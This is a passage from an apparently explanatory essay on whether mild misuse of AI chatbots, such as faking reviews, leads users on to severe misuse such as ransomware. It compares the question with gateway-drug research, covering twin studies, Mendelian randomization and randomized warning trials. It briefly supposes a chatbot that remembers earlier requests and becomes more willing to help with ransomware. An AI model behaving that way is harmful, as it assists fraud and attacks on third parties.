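| State dependence among identical users | 167 | 20 | 167 |
| Temporary troubles, no state dependence | 192 | 18 | 192 |
| Lasting differences, with a ban after the second flag | 190 | 136 | 136 |

Real effects would probably be much smaller than in the second row. Suppose the two types of user keep their different chances, but a flag raises anyone's chance in the following month by a fifth. If nobody had a flag before the first month, the expected numbers are 150, 125 and 163. The difference between two such counts would typically vary by about 17 at random, so 100,000 users are barely enough to detect the effect, though a large provider has far more.

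With a fourth month, the test can also estimate the size of the effect. Compare 1100 with 1010. Both start with a flag, end without one and contain two flags. In Heckman's model with unchanging circumstances,

*number with 1100 / number with 1010 = e^γ*

The personal terms cancel out, so the ratio estimates how much a flag multiplies the odds of another flag the next month. The econometrician Gary Chamberlain based an estimator on this kind of cancellation in the 1980s.

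The reasoning about repeated mild misuse also applies to moves between mild and severe misuse in neighbouring months. In the selection version of the invented service, about 30 users go from mild misuse in January to severe misuse in February, and about 30 do the reverse. In the pure escalation version with identical users, about 30 go from mild to severe and only one goes from severe to mild. Banning users for severe misuse would hide most moves from severe to mild, so the comparison works better for violations that lead to a warning.

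### When circumstances change

The third row of the table shows the main problem with the order test. In this example, 2 percent of users are in financial trouble in January and February, and a different 2 percent in February and March. Users have a 30 percent chance of a flag in each month they are in trouble and a 1 percent chance in any other month. No flag affects any other, but the numbers look much like those for state dependence because each user's trouble lasts two months, so their flags tend to fall in neighbouring months.

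A single project can have the same effect. Someone promoting a new restaurant may ask for fake reviews in late January and early February, then stop because the job is finished. A monthly count records this one project as flags in two consecutive months.

Changes that affect everybody also break the equality. A stricter classifier used only in February would make 110 and 011 more common than 101. If users gradually become more skilled, or the provider releases better models, flags will become more common in later months and 011 will be the most common of the three. In the mild-to-severe version, growing ability would make mild-then-severe more common than severe-then-mild even without escalation.

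The provider's own behaviour also produces similar patterns. Closer scrutiny after a first flag raises the chance of recording a second one soon afterwards, which looks like state dependence. A ban after the second flag, by contrast, prevents a third. In the last row, the 54 users who would have been 111 lose their accounts after February, so they are recorded as 110.

An unequal count therefore rules out only the simplest form of selection, in which everyone's chances stay constant. Testing other forms requires information about people's circumstances. Suppose some users lose their jobs in January and find new ones in February. If they are still more likely to fake reviews in March than similar users who kept their jobs, something that happened in January has had a lasting effect. It might be their misuse that month, but it might also be debt they took on while out of work.

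### Comparing users with themselves

The most common way to remove the personal term is a *fixed-effects* model. For each user, the researcher subtracts the user's own average from each month's figure and studies what remains. This removes anything constant about the person, including traits nobody has measured. The researcher has to assume that these traits stay constant during the study, and that no unmeasured change in circumstances affects both the earlier and the later misuse.

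This works badly when the explanation for this month's misuse is last month's misuse and the record is short. A user with a single flag in three months must, by definition, have no flag in the other two. Relative to the user's own average, a high month always has low months around it, so the flag appears to have prevented further flags. Economists call this Nickell bias, after Stephen Nickell, who worked out its size in 1981. With no true state dependence, the simple linear model gives on average

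*estimated effect = −1 / (number of months − 1)*

With three months of data, a flag will falsely seem to reduce the chance of another flag the next month by 50 percentage points. With twelve months, the false reduction is still about 9 points. Adding users doesn't reduce this error, because it depends on the length of each person's record. Dividing the year into weeks would reduce the error to about 2 points, but a single project would then spread over several periods.

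Researchers can correct for this, for example by using behaviour from two or more months earlier to predict last month's change. The usual corrections assume that temporary shocks don't carry over from one month to the next. Financial trouble that lasts a whole season would violate that assumption.

The bias takes a different form when the outcome is severe misuse and the suspected cause is earlier mild misuse, because the model is then valid only if severe misuse doesn't affect later mild misuse. That condition often fails too, since a user frightened by a malware warning may stop faking reviews, and a banned user disappears from the data.

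### The first month is not the beginning

Another approach, called *random effects*, keeps the personal term in the model and assumes that it follows some distribution across users, such as a bell curve. This avoids the subtraction, but the model must account for the link between the personal term and the first month on record. In the invented service, users flagged in the first month were much more likely than the rest to have a high liability. A model that treats the first month as unrelated to the personal term will count that existing difference as an effect of the first flag. Heckman called this the *initial-conditions problem*.

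A common solution is to let the distribution of the personal term depend on what the user did in the first month. The estimate then depends on the form chosen for that relationship, and the record provides only limited evidence about which form is right. When the record is short, a poor choice can noticeably change the estimate.

Studies of vaping exclude everyone who has already smoked by the first survey. Selya cites an analysis by Dautzenberg and colleagues in which this rule removed 64.3 percent of the teenagers who were vaping at that point, because they already smoked too. Those teenagers may have had the highest liability, or vaping may have led them to smoke especially quickly. A study that starts after they have done both can't show which explanation is right.

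AI accounts have the same gap, since a person's history rarely begins when they open an account. Someone who spent two years writing fake reviews with another company's chatbot may look like a beginner on a new account. If that experience prepared them for ransomware, a researcher analyzing the new account will attribute its effect to their disposition.

### Testing both directions

Following the same people over time can show which of two behaviours comes first. *Exploring the gateway hypothesis of e-cigarettes and tobacco* (2023) reports a study of pupils at ten schools in the Netherlands and Flanders. Among pupils who had never smoked, vaping predicted smoking a year later, with an odds ratio of 5.63. Among those who had never vaped, smoking predicted vaping, with an odds ratio of 3.10. A common liability to both behaviours would produce associations in both directions, but so would a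 real effect of each behaviour on the other. The study also lost 64 percent of its pupils within the year, and those who left may have differed from those who stayed.

The *random-intercept cross-lagged panel model* tries to separate these possibilities. It gives each person a stable average for each behaviour and looks at movements above and below that average. For mild and severe misuse, one of its two equations would be

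*Sₜ = a·Sₜ₋₁ + b·Mₜ₋₁ + chance*

where *S* and *M* are the user's severe and mild misuse measured as deviations from that user's own averages. The number *b* shows whether a month with more mild misuse than usual for that person tends to precede a month with more severe misuse than usual. The second equation swaps *S* and *M* to test the opposite direction. Older cross-lagged models leave out the stable averages, so a person who is always high on both behaviours can look like evidence that each causes the other.

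The model needs at least three rounds of data. It assumes that people's underlying averages stay constant during the study and that nothing unmeasured raises one behaviour this month and the other next month. Losing a job could do that if someone can start posting fake reviews at once but needs a few weeks to arrange a ransomware attack. The usual version treats both behaviours as continuous quantities, which suits hours of use or questionnaire scores better than rare flags.

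*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. The researchers tested both whether chatbots make people lonelier and whether lonely people turn to chatbots. The study is a useful comparison because the same argument applies to misuse.

The answer depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later increased their chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The broader measure was more stable, which could explain part of the contrast, because a real effect is easier to miss when people's scores change little.

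The researchers suggest that loneliness may lead people to chatbots, which may then make the loneliness worse. This is possible, but the evidence for each half of the cycle comes from a different measure, and neither measure clearly showed both halves. They describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. A divorce during the year could also increase both loneliness and chatbot use without either affecting the other. For AI misuse, the study is mainly a warning about measurement, since two reasonable severity scales could likewise support different conclusions about which kind of misuse leads to which.

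### Causes that are also effects

Fixed effects control for what stays constant about a person, but some influences change during the study and are partly results of earlier misuse. Suppose a user fakes reviews in January, joins a fraud forum in March as a result, fakes more reviews in April and attempts ransomware in June. The forum makes both the April reviews and the ransomware more likely, so a researcher estimating the effect of the April reviews has to adjust for it. But the January reviews led to the ransomware partly through the forum, so adjusting for it hides part of their effect. Lee and Fry had a similar problem with teenagers' friends and curiosity.

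*Marginal structural models*, which the epidemiologist James Robins and colleagues developed, handle this by weighting users instead of comparing only those with the same forum membership. Each user's weight is one divided by the probability, given their history, that they would do what they did. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 users belong to the forum by April, and 40 percent of members and 2 percent of non-members ask for fake reviews that month.

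| | Ask for reviews | Weight | Weighted number | Don't ask | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum members | 400 | 2.5 | 1,000 | 600 | 1.67 | 1,000 |
| Non-members | 180 | 50 | 9,000 | 8,820 | 1.02 | 9,000 |

Before weighting, 69 percent of the users who asked for reviews were forum members, compared with 6 percent of those who didn't. After weighting, members make up 10 percent of both groups, so forum membership can't explain a difference between them in June. The researcher calculates weights for each month in the same way, multiplies each user's weights together, and then compares users with different histories of mild misuse. The researcher never holds forum membership constant, so the estimate for January still includes any effect that works through the forum.

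The method assumes that the researcher has measured everything that influences both the mild and the severe misuse, so an unmeasured willingness to commit fraud would still bias the result. The method also requires that some users with each kind of history ask for fake reviews and some don't, because otherwise some weights can't be calculated. Other weights may be very large. Each of the 180 non-members who asked for reviews counts as 50 people, so a single ransomware attempt among them would noticeably change the estimate.

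Selya's commentary includes a simpler use of weighting, by Kim and Selya, in a survey that questioned pupils once. The odds ratio between vaping and recent smoking was 35.86 without adjustment and 4.45 after ordinary adjustment. When the researchers used the same characteristics to weight the pupils, it fell to 2.17 and was no longer significant. The interval around 2.17, from 0.62 to 7.63, is compatible with no association and with quite a strong one. The two adjusted figures also measure slightly different things, since 4.45 comes from comparing similar pupils and 2.17 from comparing whole weighted groups.

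### Groups with similar histories

Criminologists often group people by how they behave over time. Daniel Nagin developed a method that estimates several typical paths and the chance that each person follows each one. Applied to AI accounts, it might identify a large group that never breaks the rules, a smaller one that keeps faking reviews, and a few users whose violations get steadily worse.

The method describes the last group's curve without identifying what made it rise, so it doesn't establish that these users are escalators. In the invented service, where everyone's chances are constant, it should produce two flat curves, which would be useful evidence against escalation. A rising curve is harder to interpret because it would appear if the fake reviews made users bolder, if a new model made ransomware feasible in June, or if the users were losing their jobs one after another.

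The groups may not be distinct types of people. If willingness to misuse AI varies smoothly among people, the method will still divide users into a handful of groups, much as one could sort people into short, medium and tall. It would be circular to explain someone's ransomware by saying they belong to the rising group, because the ransomware is part of what put them in it.

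## Comparing people who share a background

Researchers can adjust only for traits they have measured, and comparing people with their own past controls only for what stays constant about them. Comparing relatives controls for whatever they share, even if researchers haven't measured it or don't know which parts of it matter. Twins who grow up together share parents and a home, and identical twins also share all their DNA. If only the twin who used cannabis at 15 later took cocaine, nothing the twins share can explain the difference.

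### What twins hold constant

Researchers call pairs like this *discordant*. Fraternal twins are useful as well as identical ones, because they share a home but on average only half of the genes that vary between people, as *The genetic aetiology of cannabis use* explains. For any pair,

*difference in later drug use = effect of early cannabis × difference in early cannabis + difference due to genes + difference due to separate experiences*

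The gene term is zero for identical twins but usually not for fraternal twins. Separate experiences are things that happened to only one twin, such as an accident, a teacher or a boyfriend. Each explanation for the link between early cannabis use and harder drugs therefore predicts a different pattern. The table shows whether, under each explanation, the early user should go on to harder drugs more often than the person they are compared with.

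| Explanation for the link | Unrelated people | Fraternal twins | Identical twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family surroundings | Yes | No | No |
| Genes | Yes | Yes, but less | No |
| Separate experiences | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Escalation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Twins can show that genes and family are not the whole explanation, but they can't separate escalation from separate experiences.

Comparisons within families have cast doubt on some suspected causes and supported others. Children whose mothers smoked during pregnancy are more likely to have attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). But according to *Do natural experiments have an important future*, eight studies found elevated rates of ADHD in these children's siblings too, even when the mother had not smoked while pregnant with the sibling, so something about the family probably explains much of the link. The link between smoking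 and birth weight remained strong within families. These comparisons are still imperfect, because a mother who quits for one pregnancy may have changed in other ways too.

### Australian twins and American twins

Lynskey, Heath and colleagues (2003), in *Escalation of Drug Use in Early-Onset Cannabis Users vs Co-twin Controls*, studied 311 same-sex pairs of Australian twins in which one had used cannabis before the age of 17 and the other had not. The twins were typically about 30 when they were asked about their drug use. Wellbery (2003), in *Is Early Cannabis Use a Risk Factor for Later Drug Abuse?*, reports that Lynskey's team telephoned both twins in 2,765 pairs and one twin in another 735, and that 861 people said they had used cannabis before 17. Only 36 percent of those early users belonged to the 311 pairs.

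The early users' odds of taking other drugs, becoming dependent on them or becoming dependent on alcohol were 2.1 to 5.2 times those of their twins. This kind of odds ratio depends only on pairs in which just one twin had the outcome. For example, if only the early user tried cocaine in 60 pairs and only the other twin did in 20, the odds ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3. Every result was statistically significant except the one for sedative abuse or dependence. Controlling for early drinking or smoking, childhood sexual abuse, conduct disorder, depression and other known risks barely changed the results.

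The odds ratios did not differ significantly between identical and fraternal twins, which counts against a purely genetic explanation. But the test may have been too weak to detect a difference. Suppose that in 60 identical pairs and 60 fraternal pairs, only one twin later used cocaine. Odds ratios of 1.5 for the identical twins and 3 for the fraternal twins would then not differ significantly, even though genes would explain a good part of the link.

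The more serious objection is that twins also have separate experiences, which could lead one of them to both cannabis and harder drugs. Suppose a girl of 15 starts seeing an older boy who sells drugs, and her twin sister doesn't. The boy gives her cannabis that year and cocaine two years later. She would have taken the cocaine even if she had refused the cannabis, but the pair would count as evidence for a gateway effect. But if she met him because she was looking for cannabis, the cocaine would be a result of escalation. Lynskey and colleagues themselves suggested that the company in which people use cannabis, and easier access to other drugs, might explain the associations. Drug Policy Facts' *Cannabis Use and Progression to Use of Other Drugs* quotes their statement that it was "not possible to draw strong causal conclusions" from the associations alone.

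Even small differences between twins' separate experiences could matter. In the marijuana simulation, people with the same measured propensity differed by a tenth of the usual amount, which was enough to double the odds. Identical twins very likely differ by more than that. An odds ratio of 2.1 is therefore weak evidence of escalation, though 5.2 is harder to attribute to differences in propensity.

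*Understanding the association between adolescent marijuana use and later serious drug use* (Cleveland and Wiebe, 2008) found a different result in American twins from Add Health, a national survey that followed adolescents over time. Differences in marijuana use between fraternal twins predicted later differences in their hard-drug use, even after controlling for earlier hard-drug use and friends' marijuana use, but differences between identical twins did not. This matches the "Genes" row of the table, and Cleveland and Wiebe concluded that the supposed gateway effect is better described as a genetically influenced path of development.

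The two studies asked somewhat different questions. The Australians recalled whether they had used cannabis before 17 and which drugs they had taken since. The Americans reported their drug use as it developed, and Cleveland and Wiebe subtracted one twin's use from the other's. They also controlled for hard drugs the twins had already taken, which would remove any earlier escalation, and for friends, which could remove the route that Lynskey and colleagues proposed. But they used these controls for both identical and fraternal twins, so the controls can't easily explain why the link disappeared only in identical pairs.

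Errors in people's answers might explain some of it. Identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, so a larger part of any recorded difference between them is error. In a simple model, a twin comparison recovers only this share of the true effect:

*share recovered = (reliability − similarity of twins) / (1 − similarity of twins)*

Here similarity is the correlation between the twins' recorded marijuana use. With a reliability of 0.8, and invented correlations of 0.6 for identical twins and 0.4 for fraternal ones, the comparison recovers half of the effect in identical pairs and two-thirds in fraternal pairs. A real effect would therefore look smaller in identical pairs than in fraternal ones and be easier to miss, but it would not disappear.

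### Other twin studies

Most comparisons of discordant twins from those years supported the finding of Lynskey's team. Agrawal, Lynskey and colleagues (2007), in *Contrasting models of genetic co-morbidity for cannabis and other illicit drugs*, cite three more, published between 2004 and 2006, that found a link family background did not fully explain. They add that an experience that affected only one twin, such as a trauma, could still explain this link.

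The answer also depends on the drug. *Variations of cannabis-related adverse mental health and addiction outcomes*, a review, cites a study by Few and colleagues in which early cannabis users had twice the odds of drinking regularly compared with twins who started cannabis later. *Early cannabis use and DSM-IV nicotine dependence* (2008) attributed the link between early cannabis use and nicotine dependence largely to shared genes and found no evidence that cannabis caused the dependence. These results could mean that a gateway effect exists for some drugs and not others, or that a common liability is stronger for some pairs of drugs.

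Agrawal and colleagues tested 13 models of the link between cannabis use and other drug use, using the answers of 4,152 Australian twins. In one model, cannabis use and other drug use had shared causes. In others, a liability to use cannabis raised the liability to use other drugs, or cannabis users could try other drugs without being especially liable to. For men's experimentation with drugs, the shared-causes model fitted best, but on a standard measure of fit it was only 0.4 points better than a model in which cannabis liability affected liability to other drugs, far too little to choose between them. For women, the same measure slightly favoured two models that included some influence of cannabis. In one of these, about a quarter of the women at high risk of using cannabis had an additional risk of trying other drugs that their general liability didn't explain.

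In the shared-causes model for men, the separate experiences that influenced cannabis use overlapped by 16 percent with those that influenced other drug use. That overlap could come from events such as meeting a dealer or from the effect of the cannabis itself. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that a common predisposition explains part of the link and that they could not rule out a causal effect. Their data come from the same registry and round of interviews as the 2003 study, so the two papers are not independent.

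### Inherited variants as a natural experiment

A randomised trial would remove the problem of separate experiences, but *Managing the exponential growth of Mendelian randomization studies* (2024), an editorial, points out that nobody can assign children who have never smoked to take up vaping. *Mendelian randomization* uses genetic inheritance as a substitute for this kind of assignment. At conception, chance determines which of a parent's two copies of each gene a child inherits. Some inherited variants make people slightly more likely to smoke, so carriers and non-carriers resemble the two groups in a trial that slightly raised one group's chance of smoking.

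Katikireddi, Green and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing causal relationships using genetic proxies for exposures*, explain why addiction researchers want such a method. Besides the problem of selection, it can be unclear whether smoking caused another problem or the problem caused the smoking. A person's genes were fixed before either began, and taking up smoking doesn't change them.

Suppose that 42 percent of people with a certain variant smoke at some point, compared with 40 percent of people without it. Suppose also that 20.4 percent of carriers use cannabis, compared with 20 percent of non-carriers. If the variant affects cannabis use only by making people smoke, the additional 2 percentage points of smokers must account for the additional 0.4 points of cannabis users. The estimated effect of smoking is

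*effect of the variant on cannabis use / effect of the variant on smoking = 0.4 / 2 = 0.2*

so smoking raises the chance of using cannabis by 20 percentage points among the people the variant led to smoke. Real variants have tiny effects, which is why researchers combine hundreds of them and need very large samples.

The calculation is valid under three assumptions, which *The genetic landscape of substance use disorders* sets out. The variants must be associated with smoking. They must not be associated with anything that influences both smoking and cannabis use. And they can affect cannabis use only through smoking. Researchers can directly check only the first assumption.

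### Smoking and alcohol as gateways

In *Using Mendelian randomization to explore the gateway hypothesis*, Reed, Wootton and Munafò (2021) applied the method to smoking, alcohol and illicit drugs. They used 378 genetic variants associated with ever having smoked regularly, 99 with drinks per week and eight with ever having used cannabis. The largest genetic study they drew on covered more than 1.2 million people.

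| Supposed cause | Outcome | Odds ratio | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting to smoke | Cannabis use | 1.34 | 1.24 to 1.44 |
| Starting to smoke | Cannabis dependence | 1.68 | 1.12 to 2.51 |
| Starting to smoke | Cocaine dependence | 1.21 | 0.58 to 2.53 |
| Starting to smoke | Opioid dependence | 1.41 | 0.62 to 3.20 |
| Drinks per week | Cannabis use | 0.55 | 0.16 to 1.93 |
| Drinks per week | Cannabis dependence | 2.73 | 0.62 to 11.95 |
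| Cannabis use | Starting to smoke | 1.39 | 1.08 to 1.80 |

The 1.34 is the change in the odds of using cannabis when a person's genetic tendency multiplies the odds of smoking by about 2.7, not the difference in odds between smokers and non-smokers. Reed and colleagues emphasize the direction of the effects more than their size.

Smoking, but not alcohol, therefore looks like a possible gateway to cannabis. When Reed and colleagues analysed smoking and drinking together, smoking still affected cannabis use (odds ratio 1.35), but drinking had no clear effect. The results for cocaine and opioids are inconclusive. The cocaine data, for example, came from 1,809 dependent people and only 292 others, and the interval runs from a 42 percent reduction in the odds to more than a doubling.

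The analysis included several checks for variants that affect cannabis use by a route other than smoking. One check, the weighted median, gives the right answer as long as valid variants carry at least half of the weight. Another, MR-Egger, plots each variant's effect on cannabis use against its effect on smoking and fits a line through the points. A variant with no effect on smoking should have no effect on cannabis use, so if the line doesn't pass through zero, the variants probably affect cannabis use by some other route. The team also repeated the analysis leaving out one variant at a time.

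The estimates for smoking and cannabis use were all in the same direction, and this did not depend on any single variant. But only the weighted median clearly supported the main result, and the estimates from different variants varied more than chance would explain. Reed and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and describe the results as exploratory.

The last row of the table shows an effect of cannabis on starting to smoke tobacco, which is hard to reconcile with the gateway hypothesis because most people who use both drugs smoke tobacco first. The effect may be a sign that something else causes both. It may also be real, since many people smoke cannabis mixed with tobacco. We can't use the genetic variants to distinguish these explanations, because all but one of the eight cannabis variants tend to be inherited together with variants for smoking. Reed and colleagues concluded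 that their findings support the gateway hypothesis to some extent but also point to a possible common cause.

### A variant for taking risks

Suppose a genetic variant doesn't affect smoking directly but makes people more willing to take risks. Risk-takers are more likely to smoke and to use cannabis, so carriers of the variant will do more of both. A researcher using this method will then conclude that smoking causes cannabis use, even if it doesn't.

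The usual checks would miss this. Let *g* be the variant's effect on risk-taking, and let risk-taking raise smoking by *a* and cannabis use by *b*. The estimated effect of smoking is then

*(g × b) / (g × a) = b / a*

The size of each variant's effect cancels out, so every variant that works through risk-taking produces the same wrong estimate. The weighted median will match the average, leaving out one variant will not change the result, and the MR-Egger line will pass through zero. Matching estimates are reassuring only if the variants affect smoking in different ways.

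There is now good evidence that the smoking variants work partly like this. Reed, Wootton and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring pleiotropy in Mendelian randomisation analyses*, combined variants linked to starting to smoke into a score and tested it in up to 336,988 British adults. The score predicted most of 13 traits that smoking could not plausibly cause, including a willingness to take risks and a liking for cabbage. In a separate group of 10-year-olds, those with higher scores were less likely to avoid risks, although hardly any could have started smoking. Their parents' smoking might explain some of this, but the researchers expected any effect to be very small.

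A score for how heavily smokers smoke had far fewer of these stray associations, probably because it reflects how the body responds to nicotine. A variant that acts on nicotine receptors should therefore make a better test. Rajabi and colleagues used one in 2021 to study smoking and opium use in Iran, and concluded that smoking is a gateway to opium. Michael Vanyukov, who led the 2012 review favouring common liability, published a critique in 2022. According to a summary on Neurotorium, a teaching website about the brain, his objections included that the variant may not be a suitable instrument and that the study defined the competing hypotheses badly. Vanyukov also argued that the data were fully consistent with common liability.

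The objection to the variant is strong. The variant lies in a gene for a nicotine receptor that researchers have also linked to morphine dependence, so it could affect opium use independently of smoking. Looking at people who have never smoked would be a good test. If the variant predicts opium use among them too, it must affect opium use by some route other than smoking.

Vanyukov also criticised the 2021 study of smoking and alcohol, in a letter titled *There is no causality in the "gateway hypothesis"*. The study team replied with *Response to Vanyukov: Why causality is a valid question for the gateway hypothesis*. The dispute is partly about what "gateway" means, but whether smoking leads people to use cannabis is a reasonable question whatever the hypothesis originally meant. The two sides are also closer on the evidence than the titles make them appear, because the 2021 paper had already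 named a shared risk factor as a possible explanation, and the 2024 paper by much the same team strengthened the case for that explanation.

Larger genetic studies haven't resolved the problem. *Genetic influences and causal pathways shared between cannabis use disorder* reported that cannabis use disorder affected every trait it analysed, and that the effects ran in both directions for opioid use disorder, problem drinking and starting to smoke. Each of these problems may cause the others, but a common liability would produce the same result. Munafò, Brown and colleagues, who wrote the 2024 editorial, now say that simple studies of this kind "offer little more than a conventional observational study" unless they use additional methods. Munafò also co-wrote the 2021 gateway study.

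### Looking for an AI user's twin

No published study seems to have compared AI users in this way. Real twins would be the most direct choice. A twin registry could ask its members whether they had used chatbots to break rules, or invite them to donate their chat histories. Finding enough cases would be difficult. If 10,000 pairs took part and only one twin had engaged in mild misuse in 5 percent of them, there would be 500 useful pairs. If 2 percent of those 500 mild misusers went on to severe misuse, there would be ten cases, and a survey would miss some of them because not everyone would admit to it.

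A provider can compare many more people but knows much less about what they have in common. It could compare two people in the same organisation, one of whom has faked reviews. They work under the same employer's rules and probably use the same model with the same safeguards. A new model or a change in the company's fortunes would affect both at about the same time. But colleagues don't share genes or a childhood, and their jobs may give them different reasons and opportunities to misuse the service. They may also copy each other. If the person who fakes reviews teaches a colleague to do worse things, the comparison will underestimate the harm, because the behaviour of both will have changed.

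Matching users by organisation might achieve little, as the invented service with 100,000 users shows. Suppose that high-liability users make up 11 percent of users in a tenth of organisations and 1 percent in the rest, which still gives 2 percent overall, and that mild misuse still has no effect on anyone. Across the whole service, users with a mild violation were 23.5 times as likely as others to commit severe misuse the next month. Among colleagues, the ratio would be 9.6 in the riskier organisations and 25.8 in the ordinary ones. Matching by organisation helps only if colleagues are very similar in their liability to misuse, and even an elevenfold difference between organisations leaves most of the variation within them.

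Users who joined through the same channel are easier to find. A provider could compare people who signed up in the same week after clicking the same advertisement. They would have started with the same model and rules, and had their accounts for the same length of time. If the channel was narrow, such as a video about making money from fake reviews, they may also have had similar motives. If the advertisement was general, they may have little else in common. This comparison does not control for differences in disposition, skill or later circumstances, so it is closer to ordinary statistical adjustment than to a twin study.

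Comparing one person's accounts on two services has an advantage over comparing twins, because genes, upbringing, disposition and most current circumstances are the same for both accounts. If the person loses a job, the loss affects both accounts at once, whereas comparing one account with its own past would confuse the effect of the job loss with the effect of earlier misuse.

This comparison also removes much of what researchers want to find. If faking reviews on one service makes a person bolder, the person will be bolder on both, and the accounts will not differ even though the misuse has escalated. The comparison mostly captures the effect of the service itself, such as a chatbot that remembers earlier requests and becomes more willing to help. That effect is also hard to isolate, because people choose which service to use for each task. Someone might use a work account for harmless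 writing and seek help with ransomware on a service with weaker safeguards. No single company normally sees both accounts, and linking them would require companies to share records about named people, or users to donate their own.

AI misuse has no equivalent of a genetic instrument. Such an instrument would have to be assigned by chance before a person opened an account, make mild misuse more likely, and affect severe misuse only through mild misuse. An account number may be random, but it doesn't influence behaviour. Genes that encourage risk-taking might, but they would probably make mild and severe misuse more likely at the same time, which is the problem the smoking variants already have. Any random push towards or away from mild misuse would have to come from outside the user, such as from a change the provider makes to its product or rules.

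## Experiments and changes imposed from outside

A provider can test whether a warning works by choosing at random which users receive it. If the groups are large, they will have about the same proportions of people willing to commit fraud, people short of money and people with unusual skill, even though nobody has measured these characteristics. The comparisons described so far deal only with differences that researchers have measured, that stay constant, or that relatives share, but random assignment also deals with the rest.

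However, what a trial tests depends on what the provider assigns. A trial that changes how much mild misuse takes place tests whether mild misuse causes severe misuse. A trial that changes how the provider responds to mild misuse tests whether the response reduces severe misuse. Nearly all existing experiments are of the second kind, and it is easy to mistake their results for evidence of escalation.

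### Why a successful warning doesn't prove escalation

Suppose a provider refuses every request for fake reviews and also sends a warning to a random half of the users who ask. Over the next six months, 30 percent of the warned users ask for fake reviews again, compared with 40 percent of the others, and 1.5 percent attempt something severe, compared with 2.0 percent. The warning evidently works. A believer in escalation might go further and divide the fall in severe misuse by the fall in mild misuse:

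*0.5 / 10 = 0.05*

On this reading, stopping someone's mild misuse lowers their chance of severe misuse by 5 percentage points. This calculation assumes that the warning affects severe misuse only by reducing mild misuse, and geneticists make an equivalent assumption when they do the same calculation with variants that affect smoking. The assumption is hard to believe here, because users who get a warning learn that the provider is watching, which is a good reason to give up on ransomware even if they keep faking reviews. Under pure selection, a user who had planned both might drop both after a warning, which would produce the same numbers.

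If a warning failed to reduce severe misuse, that wouldn't refute escalation either. The warning might have left mild misuse unchanged, in which case it didn't test escalation, or it might have angered some users enough to cancel out the benefit.

To test escalation, the provider has to change the amount of mild misuse without changing what users believe about the risks of severe misuse. For a random half of users, the chatbot could respond to requests for fake reviews by drafting a message that invites real customers to write reviews, without mentioning rules. If those users later attempted ransomware less often than users under the existing safeguards, deterrence probably wouldn't explain the difference. Discouragement still could, since someone who can't get fake reviews may conclude that the chatbot is useless for any fraud.

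### What a provider should not assign

The most direct test of escalation would grant some users' harmful requests at random and refuse the rest, but nobody should run it. Phishing emails, for example, would reach people who never agreed to take part, and if escalation is real, the researchers would turn some participants into worse offenders. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, add that malicious users could exploit random gaps in moderation. Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019), in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, declined to experiment on the Reddit forum they studied because they did not want to disrupt it or remove comments at random.

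An acceptable trial gives one group an additional protection and leaves the other with the existing ones. The provider can refuse severe requests from everyone and count the attempts, so the study can measure an outcome without giving anyone working ransomware. The trial must exclude credible threats to people, because the provider has to respond to them in both groups.

### Warnings and prompts

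CrimeSolutions, a US government site that rates crime-prevention programmes, describes trials of this kind by Jeremy Prichard and colleagues in Australia. The researchers built a bodybuilding website and advertised it to young men on social media. The site carried a fake advertisement for "barely legal" pornography, a legal stand-in for child abuse material. Visitors who clicked on it were randomly assigned either to go straight to a landing page or to see one of four warnings first. Anyone who then clicked "enter" saw a notice about routine maintenance instead of pornography.

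According to *Effects of automated messages on internet users* (2022), the trial had 419 participants. Of the 100 who saw no warning, 73 percent tried to enter, compared with 48 percent of the 99 who read that viewing such material could lead to arrest. By a rough calculation, the true difference is between 12 and 38 percentage points. CrimeSolutions based its rating on this warning and did not assess the other three.

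A second trial, *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, used a fake site that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Sixty percent of the men who saw no warning tried to enter, compared with 43 percent of those who read a warning and 38 percent of those who also saw an animation.

These trials are good evidence that a warning can stop people who have just taken one step towards an offence from taking the next. They can't show whether the first step caused the second, because participants in every group had already clicked on the advertisement. They also measured only a single click, made shortly after the warning. The researchers kept no identifying information except IP addresses, so they couldn't tell whether a man who stopped looked for the same thing elsewhere that evening.

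*Reconsidering Tweets* (2021) also measured later behaviour. Twitter prompted a random group of users to reconsider when they were about to post an offensive tweet. They cancelled 9 percent of these tweets and revised 22 percent, and they posted 6 percent fewer offensive tweets overall. Part of that reduction came in later tweets. Holding back once may have made people less likely to post another insult, which would be the reverse of escalation. But the prompt also reminded them that Twitter could detect offensive tweets, and that alone could have made them more careful.

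Prompts may also change the behaviour of people other than those who might escalate. In *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 97,616 Reddit users in 33 communities to see or not see their community's rules while drafting a post. Over 28 days, Reddit's automatic filter removed 35 percent fewer posts by users who saw the rules, and other members reported 9 percent fewer. The number removed by human moderators barely changed. Many of the rules were about format, such as ending a title with a question mark, so the prompts probably helped people who were willing to comply but didn't know how. A prompt on an AI service could likewise prevent a lot of mild misuse by people who were never going to do anything severe. Severe misuse would then hardly change, even if escalation were common among the people who ignored the prompt.

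Researchers have also tested chatbot refusals, but only to see how people feel about them. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), flat refusals got the most negative reactions, and replies that complied in part got the least negative. Nobody followed the participants to see which style led to less misuse.

Random assignment has its own assumptions. One user's assignment must not affect another's behaviour. This assumption fails if a person has two accounts in different groups, or if warned users tell a forum how to avoid the warnings. The provider also has to detect misuse equally well in both groups. If a warning automatically brings closer scrutiny, the warned group's misuse will seem more common, relative to the other group's, than it is.

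### Bad moods and other people's trolling

A different set of experiments tested whether circumstances can make ordinary people misbehave. In *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) gave 667 online workers either an easy quiz or one that was nearly impossible in the time allowed. Those given the easy quiz got an average of 11.2 out of 15 questions right. Those given the hard one averaged 1.9 and ended up in a measurably worse mood. Everyone then discussed a news article in a thread that opened with either three ordinary comments or three troll posts. Two raters who did not know the conditions judged the participants' posts. The table shows the share that counted as trolling.

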